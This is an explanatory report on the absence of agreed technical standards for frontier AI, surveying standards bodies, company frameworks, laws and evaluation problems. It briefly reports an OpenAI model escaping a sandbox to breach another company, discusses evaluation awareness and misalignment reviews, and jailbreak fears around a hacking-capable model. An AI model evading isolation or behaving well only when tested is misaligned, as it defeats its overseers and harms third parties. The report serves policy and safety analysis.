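# Missing technical standards for frontier AI and the debate over publishing every advance

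## What is a technical standard, and what does publishing an AI advance mean?

A technical standard is a written specification of how to make a product, run a test or carry out a process, precise enough for someone else to check whether it was followed. Standards specify the shape of a USB-C plug, the messages that web browsers and servers exchange, and the thickness of a boiler's wall. Most are voluntary and come from standards bodies, organisations whose committees of companies, researchers, officials and others write them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has few such standards. Its developers keep producing advances, which are new methods, models, capabilities and discoveries that other people could use or build on, in some cases to cause serious harm. People disagree about whether the shortage of standards should affect what developers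 publish, and they use both "standard" and "publish" loosely.

The official meaning of "standard" is broad. In Circular A-119, which instructs US federal agencies, the White House budget office, OMB (2020), counts rules, guidelines, definitions of terms, test methods, labelling requirements and management practices as technical standards. It excludes codes of ethics and professional standards of conduct. That exclusion matters for AI because governments and companies have issued many statements of principle. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the same distinction because nobody can tell from an abstract principle such as fairness or transparency how to build or use a particular system. They also note a looser usage, the "de facto standard", meaning one firm's design that comes to dominate the market. Their example is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations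 on its chips, which was at one point nearly indispensable for training advanced models, though no committee had ever agreed on it.

### How a committee makes a consensus standard

A consensus standard is written by an open committee, which adopts it only after addressing sustained objections. OMB expects the standards body to let interested parties take part, prevent any single interest from dominating, give people enough time and documents to prepare objections, and hear appeals about procedure. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits standards developers and requires them to follow its Essential Requirements. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 version was still in effect.

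The best-established international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies and committees. ISO (2026) told its members in May that the two organisations would follow a single set of procedures from 5 October 2026. Those procedures, the ISO/IEC (2026) Directives, describe in detail how a standard moves from proposal to publication.

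A national body, another committee or one of a few other eligible parties first submits a proposal, with at least an outline of a draft and a nominee to lead the project. The committee's participating members then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and a vote against it isn't counted unless the country gives a reason. Four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work.

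The experts form a working group. According to ISO, they act independently rather than as national delegates, and they revise the draft until they agree on it. The draft then goes to the full committee, whose members have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Objectors have a right to be heard and to have the committee try in good faith to resolve their objections, but they have no veto, and the committee's leaders may proceed if the attempt fails.

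The next stage is public comment, when ISO or IEC sends the draft to every national body for a twelve-week vote. ISO's national bodies consult as widely as they can in their own countries and base their votes on the comments. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee can put a final draft to a six-week vote under the same thresholds, and from then on nobody may change its technical content.

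At their default lengths, these votes and comment rounds take a total of 38 weeks, not counting time for writing or meetings. A project that has not reached the final stage within 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless the committee has obtained its one extension of up to a year.

Under a scheme that takes effect in May 2027, each published standard has a "stability date", before which the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. For a first edition, that date is at most five years after publication, and each confirmation can add up to twelve years. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes much the same stages for standards bodies in general, and adds that standards for fast-changing technologies such as AI will probably need revision more often than the customary every five years.

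Committees that need to publish quickly can issue something less than a full standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject still in development and needs a two-thirds vote. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority and lasts six years at most. A Technical Report contains no requirements, so a document can carry an ISO number without anyone having agreed on a requirement.

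### A certificate and a pressure rating

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. A familiar example is ISO 9001, on quality management, which dates from 1987. According to NSF's *ISO 9001 Quality Management Systems (QMS) Certification*, a new edition came out in September 2026. ISO explains that independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, issue the certificates, and that national accreditation bodies may vet the certifiers.

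If a tap factory has an ISO 9001 certificate, a visitor can infer that auditors found an orderly system for meeting customers' requirements, but not that the taps don't leak. In a joint statement, ISO and the IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, say that ISO 9001 sets requirements for the management system and none for the product, and that a certificate does not imply that the product is superior.

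A performance standard sets a measurable result that a product must reach and leaves the method to the maker. A boiler's pressure rating is one example. US rules for ships in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) require each new boiler to undergo a hydrostatic test after installation, in which engineers fill it with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its maximum allowable working pressure. If the rating is 200 pounds per square inch, the boiler has to hold at 300, and one that splits at 250 fails regardless of its paperwork.

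Many standards combine performance requirements, which specify a result, with prescriptive requirements, which specify how to achieve it. The same ship rules include a formula for wall thickness and a ban on threaded boiler tubes, both of which are prescriptive. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible because they leave more freedom in how to reach the result.

A pressure limit is useful only because engineers already agree on how to measure pressure. Without that agreement, a committee has to settle the measurement before the limit, or at least settle both together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on government bodies that test AI models, treats measurement standards and performance standards as a single group because the two largely overlap for frontier AI.

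### How a voluntary standard comes to bind people

Nobody has to follow a consensus standard merely because a committee published it, but governments can write it into law, as many did with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to ASME's history, *140 Years and Counting*, the disaster led the state to set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its boiler laws in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published a code in 1915. By ASME's account, the code grew from 114 pages to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition. By the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had written parts of it into law.

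Lawmakers usually do this by citation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 52—Power Boilers* makes one section of the engineers' code compulsory for ships' boilers and includes a table of the paragraphs that the Coast Guard has modified or replaced. In July 2026 the 2019 edition was still binding, because the Coast Guard must publish a notice before it can enforce any other. A drawback of citation is that when the committee improves its text, the law keeps the old version until officials act.

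The European Union has a softer method. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, for a standard that fits a particular law, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This harmonised standard remains voluntary, but a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law. The Commission also endorses codes of practice as voluntary aids to compliance, but following one does not bring that presumption.

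Buyers can push firms to adopt a standard as effectively as legislators can. OMB directs US agencies to use consensus standards in their purchasing as well as their regulations, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. ISO lists government tenders and supplier approval among the situations in which customers commonly ask for ISO 9001 certification, and firms that want those contracts pay for the audit. Insurers can apply the same pressure. Boiler Connection's *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Overview* reports that they routinely require compliance with NFPA 85, a US code against furnace explosions, even in places that have not formally adopted it. One trade site's report is thin evidence, but the practice makes commercial sense.

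Liability applies after harm has occurred. In a negligence case, a common-law court may treat departure from an accepted industry standard as evidence that the maker took too little care. Compliance is evidence that the maker took enough care, but it is seldom conclusive.

All these routes depend on somebody competent to do the checking. For ships' boilers, an inspector commissioned by a national board carries out the inspections set out in the engineers' code, and a marine inspector examines the boiler again once it is in the ship. Buyers and insurers can rely on certification instead of sending their own inspectors.

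### Four tests

A call for "effective, consensually created" standards for frontier AI asks for several things at once, and a document can have some of them and lack the rest. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Testable technical content. Two competent people who check the same system against the text should reach the same verdict.
2. Broad agreement. Rival developers and people outside the industry took part in an open process and, on the whole, accepted the outcome.
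3. Coverage of frontier AI. The text deals with the most capable general-purpose models and the dangers particular to them, which a standard for software or for AI in general may not do.
4. Consequences for breach. Whoever fails to comply loses something that matters, such as the right to sell, a contract, insurance cover or a lawsuit.

Three of these closely resemble factors that OMB gives agencies for judging any standard: how clear and detailed the wording is (it can have too much detail or too little), how open and balanced the drafting was, and whether the agency could enforce compliance. Coverage is added here because the subject requires it.

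The boiler code passes every test except coverage. ISO 9001 has broad agreement behind it, and contracts attach consequences to it, but an auditor can test only the organisation. Ignoring CUDA had market consequences, though no agreement stood behind it. Doing well on every test is also hard. Mueller and Yoo observe that detailed specifications give the clearest guidance but are the first to go out of date.

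### The forms that publication takes

A developer who has published an AI advance may not be able to withdraw it the way a committee can withdraw a standard that turns out badly. How much control the developer keeps depends on what they published.

The least a developer can publish is an idea or a bare result, such as that a certain training trick works or that a certain kind of cipher has a flaw. This may take only one sentence. Nobody can take it back, because people can't be made to forget it. Even a result without its method is of some use to others, because they now know that the search is worth the effort and roughly where to begin.

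A full method gives enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce the result. For a model, that means its design, training data, and training steps and settings; for a mathematical discovery, it means the argument itself. A journal can retract a paper, but retraction only attaches a warning and doesn't remove existing copies. Cost still limits the use of a published method. A reader who knows exactly how to train a frontier model may lack the chips and money to do it, while using a short mathematical argument may require only a laptop.

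Published code saves readers the work of turning a method into a running program, so they need less skill to use it. The author can delete the public copy within minutes, but anyone who has already downloaded the code can keep it and post it again. A licence can forbid harmful uses, which gives the author a legal claim against an identifiable company but very little recourse against an anonymous attacker.

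Model weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them, and they embody most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall or repair the copies, so a flaw discovered a month later remains in every copy whose owner does not replace it.

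When a developer gives users access to a model, it keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can log requests, add filters, suspend a customer or shut the service down, so access is the only form of publication that it can end. Users still keep the answers they have already received, and may have learned something dangerous from them or used them to train a model of their own.

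Developers combine these forms. A developer may release a model's weights but keep the training data private, or announce a result without the method. Withholding means keeping back all or part of an advance. Restricted access means that only selected or vetted users can work with an advance. In a staged release, the developer releases an advance in steps and watches for misuse, the deliberate use of it to cause serious harm, before each new step. Staging a model is fairly simple because the developer can start by offering access and release the weights later or never. A discovery made by a model, such as a proof or a way of breaking a cipher, offers fewer steps because it consists of an idea and a method, which the developer cannot withdraw once they are public.

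Some people argue that because frontier AI lacks agreed standards, not every advance that could be misused should be published.

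## Which standards for frontier AI exist, and what do they leave out?

Rules for frontier AI already appear in international standards, a US government framework, a European code, company policies, state laws, a White House accord and Chinese national standards. An American committee has also begun work on a consensus standard. None of these passes all four tests. Most fail on testable technical content, because they have developers manage risk but let each developer decide how much risk is too much.

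### General AI standards

The main international AI standards come from a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, which dates from 2017 and has ANSI as its secretariat, according to ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023 and the AI counterpart of ISO 9001. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and consider the 38 controls in an annex, justifying any it leaves out. ISO/IEC 23894, published earlier in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk but contains no requirements, so organisations can't be certified against it.

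Neither document includes a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or sets a level of that ability at which the developer must stop. The organisation sets its own limits, and the auditor checks that the organisation has a procedure and follows it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate. As with ISO 9001, a customer can infer nothing about the product from the certificate, such as how well a particular Anthropic model resists misuse.

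The standards also cover general-purpose models poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that both standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task, and were largely developed before general-purpose models arrived. Risk management normally starts with a statement of what the product is for. The developer of a system that reads X-rays can write one in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its developer must also consider foreseeable misuse. The paper reports that methods for doing this are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

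The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, has similar strengths and weaknesses. NIST published it in January 2023 after more than 240 organisations contributed through a public process. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists desirable outcomes under each. When mapping, for example, an organisation records why it is building a system, who has a stake in it and where people will use it. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds risks more relevant to frontier AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers still choose their own measurements and limits, so it would be hard to show that any of them had failed to comply.

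NIST does not call the framework a standard. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides, distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that agencies produce from standards, which are established by consensus. The framework is still influential. At a standards summit in July 2026, Schlenoff, who heads NIST's division for AI research, measurement and standards, quoted IBM's statement that American "AI Diplomacy" should keep using the framework to align allies' policies, along with similar praise from Microsoft. Both companies were responding to a White House consultation. Their praise is good evidence that large firms want to keep the framework, though it does little to show that the framework constrains them.

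### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a frontier standard because its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the final version appeared in July 2025. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer that signs must write a safety framework and assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents.

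An official can check most of these duties, but each signatory defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable. Two developers could therefore follow the Code faithfully while one releases a model that the other would have held back. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates how much the Code leaves open. It draws mainly on the safety chapter and combines suggested wording with placeholders for the company to fill in.

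Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act's underlying duties are compulsory, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies, but does not give it the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Europe's harmonised standards for AI are behind schedule.

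### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Much of what the Code requires began in companies' own safety frameworks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. A typical framework lists a few dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests new models against these thresholds and promises stronger safeguards or a delay if a model crosses one.

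Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria to establish what each company had committed to. They did this because legislators increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

Some frameworks contain numerical thresholds, but these describe the size of a disaster, which nobody can measure before a model is released. *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, an article on the trade site Blockport, reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. California's law on frontier AI uses almost the same figures. Testers need something they can measure in advance,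 such as how much better novices do at a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, and each company chooses its own measure and cut-off.

The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend that AI researchers use the term but leave out much of the method. Aerospace engineers begin the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired, so their confidence in an engine rests on many design decisions as well as on tests. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to be written at the end of development and to rely on developers having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

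If developers adopted the older safety-case method, outsiders would have more to examine, but not necessarily a fixed criterion for passing. Feakins and colleagues themselves object to a proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit a particular system and change with it. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same safety case.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that frontier AI has no "common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, whereas AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The proposal would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months. The document is advocacy, and its timetable looks optimistic, but the comparison with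 nuclear facilities is fair.

### State laws that enforce the frameworks

Three American states have made frameworks or audits compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

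The law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but leaves the substance to the developer, who must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. Developers have a reason to promise less, because a company can comply by following a lax framework but breaks the law if it falls short of a strict one. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", a requirement that will mean more once standards for frontier AI exist.

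New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), a payments-industry publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but both states leave the content of the framework to the developer.

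*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own policy, but the law sets no technical limits for models, so the auditor has to judge the company largely by that policy.

### The White House Accord

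On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
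- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

This structure is sensible for a company and familiar from banking, but the Accord gives no figure for how dangerous a capability may become or how reliable a control must be. It also sets no date by which the audits must begin and no penalty for a company that never arranges one. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but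 named no members.

Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories also had some of the controls already. OpenAI had such controls, but in August it disclosed that one of its models had got round a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then breached another company, Hugging Face. A company could have all four layers and still suffer a failure like that, because the Accord does not specify how well a control has to perform.

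The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the Accord may yet lead to something more specific. Eight days earlier, OpenAI, one of the six, had proposed international standards that included ways of tracking the risk of misaligned models (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

### Enforcement without a published criterion

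In June, the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market without publishing a technical test. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the scheme. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and a participating developer then gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The order has no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing the partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

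The order explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department suspended access for all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To comply, the company had to turn off both models for all customers. It restored them on 1 July.

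Officials appear to have acted because they feared that a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, would let unapproved users reach Fable's hacking abilities. Transformer points out that they made the decision without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, a condition Anthropic could not have met by changing its model.

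The legal basis was also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export regulations a "strained fit". Officials could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a rule that the same administration had rescinded in May 2025.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of to everyone as it had planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that persistently criticizes Trump, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The Center nevertheless accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

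Its complaint about secrecy does not depend on its politics. In early July the government was still negotiating voluntary release standards with companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Late that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) found it unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. The administration finished its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covers. Conner also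 wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent sources on whether this is licensing.

The classified benchmark may well be precise, but it cannot serve as a standard while it is secret, because developers outside the scheme cannot build to it and independent experts cannot tell whether officials applied it correctly. A defence of the order in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous threshold is a sturdy foundation for a mandatory system, and that the mistake was to leave it voluntary. The government also has models to practise on from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which signed testing agreements with a centre within NIST in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026).

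### China's national standards

China has some of the most exact AI standards. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which covers the security of generative AI services, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. Under TC260-003, a provider must have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of test questions must also be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of the questions on a list it should answer.

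These are performance requirements, like a boiler's pressure rating, although people may disagree about whether a particular answer is acceptable. They mostly concern content. The committee listed 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could avoid all 31 in its answers and still be able to break into a power company's network.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is formally voluntary. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the authorities, who expect it to meet the requirements. The standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. The committee works under government direction and mainly with Chinese firms and institutes, so these standards have at most domestic support.

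China relies on the same kinds of documents as the West to address the dangers specific to frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists Chinese rules on generative services, content labels, human-like chatbots and AI agents. It also lists a safety commitment that an industry alliance persuaded companies to sign, and a voluntary risk framework, now in its second version, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

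Qiao and colleagues also compared how well 24 countries had prepared to govern frontier AI. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only about a fifth had them for reducing a model's risks and controlling its deployment. This suggests that many countries can write a standard for frontier AI but far fewer could act on the results of applying it. The comparison relies on public information and cannot show how well any arrangement works.

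### The consensus project on frontier AI

Only one of these efforts aims to produce a consensus standard specifically for frontier AI. In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an ANSI-accredited standards developer, invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join project INCITS 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project concerns the most advanced general-purpose systems and their possible contribution to cyber and biological threats. It is meant to cover risk management from beginning to end, and the Frontier Model Forum supports it.

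The project is at an early stage, and the "x" in its number is a placeholder for the publication year. Experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley were due to discuss it at ANSI's summit on 29 July. ANSI's account of that day, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), mentions no draft. Speakers at the summit were still considering how thresholds and threat modelling might substitute for data that does not yet exist, and how abstract a standard should be if it is to last.

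Writing a standard in abstract terms keeps it from going out of date but makes it harder to test against. The word "framework" in the title suggests a management-system standard. Once finished, such a standard would meet the criteria of agreement and coverage but again leave developers to set the limits. Even so, it could quickly acquire legal force. US policy directs federal agencies to use consensus standards where they can, and California already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate them.

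### Is a standard already forming?

Some people in the field think this picture is too bleak. The Frontier Model Forum takes the twelve published frameworks as evidence of "a growing industry consensus". Speakers at the ANSI summit argued that frontier risk assessment builds on decades of existing practice and that much of the remaining work is fitting AI into systems that organisations already run. The documents also increasingly refer to one another. OpenAI has mapped its framework to both the European Code and California's law, and METR's sample shows other companies how to follow the Code. The same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion appear in both a statute and a company's policy.

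The history of the boiler code offers some support for this view. Massachusetts had boiler laws seven years before the engineers published the code, so one state's rules and the industry's practices came before the consensus standard. Frontier AI may be at a similar stage, with some rules and practices in place but no consensus standard yet.

Safety frameworks for frontier AI have converged on an outline, which is to identify dangers, set thresholds, test models, add safeguards and report incidents. This gives a committee starting today far more to work with than it would have had in 2023. But the thresholds and testing methods have not converged, so two inspectors examining the same model have no common basis for a verdict. Standards that are still being developed are also little help to someone who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

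The table shows whether each instrument met the four tests in late 2026. "Partly" means an instrument met a test for only some of its content or users.

| Instrument | Testable technical content | Broad agreement | Coverage of frontier AI | Consequences for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Fails: auditors can check the organisation, not the model | Passes | Fails: mainly narrow AI | Partly: contracts may require a 42001 certificate |
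| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Fails: no measurements or limits | Passes, though not a consensus standard | Partly: 2024 supplement on generative AI | Fails |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: duties are checkable, but signatories set the risk limits | Partly: wide participation, but Meta refused to sign | Passes | Partly: signing is voluntary, but fines back the underlying law |
| Companies' own frameworks | Partly: each company has its own thresholds and tests | Fails: each company writes its own | Passes | Fails, except where a law enforces them |
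| California, New York and Illinois laws | Fails: developers supply the technical content | Fails: no agreed technical text behind them | Passes | Passes |
| White House Accord | Fails: no yardstick | Fails: six companies and the president | Passes | Fails: no deadline or penalty |
| US model-access framework | Fails: the benchmark is classified | Fails: agencies decide in private | Partly: hacking ability only | Passes in practice: two models withdrawn in June |
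| China's generative AI standards | Passes for content | Partly: mainly domestic | Fails: little on frontier dangers | Passes: needed for public release |
| INCITS 594202x | Fails for now: no published text | Not yet: open process, no outcome | Passes in its stated scope | Fails for now |

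## Why are agreed standards for frontier AI so hard to make?

Nobody can reliably measure some of the dangers of frontier AI, so a committee would struggle to set a limit on dangerous models even if every developer were willing. Where a measurement does exist, new models can make it obsolete before a committee has finished voting. The companies that know most have little commercial reason to agree on a common standard, and some reason to keep their evidence private. The central question is how much risk to accept, and engineers can't settle that for everyone else.

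### Measuring the danger

Measurement is weakest for loss of control, the danger that a model works against its developer's intentions and people can't stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than sixty pages to whether the company's models might be misaligned in this way, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It rates severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed as "very unlikely", and the catastrophic harm, if such misalignment did exist, as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These ratings are judgements based partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, and a second team could rate the same evidence differently without making a mistake.

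METR, the evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

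For anyone drafting a standard, the most serious doubt is whether Anthropic's methods can detect a dangerous model. If they would have produced much the same answer for a dangerous model, auditors applying a standard built on those methods would pass dangerous models too.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication, but it asked for no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because they had seen examples left out of the public version. An outsider who read only that version would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

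Anthropic lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might also recognise tests (which researchers call evaluation awareness) more often than it believes. An inspector's presence doesn't affect whether a boiler bursts at 300 pounds per square inch, but a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test.

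A second danger, that models could automate AI research and might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it, has produced a similar problem. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for such models, and METR reviewed the company's case twice in 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had far more access for the second review, including a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

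So an experienced evaluator with private data and a written threshold could reach no firmer conclusion than "plausible". Such a threshold can't yet serve as a standard, because two competent people can't be expected to reach the same verdict on it. Anthropic had also revised the threshold, along with its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, since its previous risk report. The changes may well have been improvements, but they make results from different months hard to compare.

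Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works with METR, thinks the problem is general. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "to put it generously, nascent". Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just better at the benchmark. In Cotra's view, companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and talk of auditing them is premature. Cotra and METR are not independent sources, but Anthropic's list of limitations also supports this view, even though Anthropic has reason to prefer a more flattering picture.

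### The pace of change

Hacking is easier to measure, because a model either gets into a network or doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower.

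The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no built-in weak path for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the next generation succeeded in every run that finished, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

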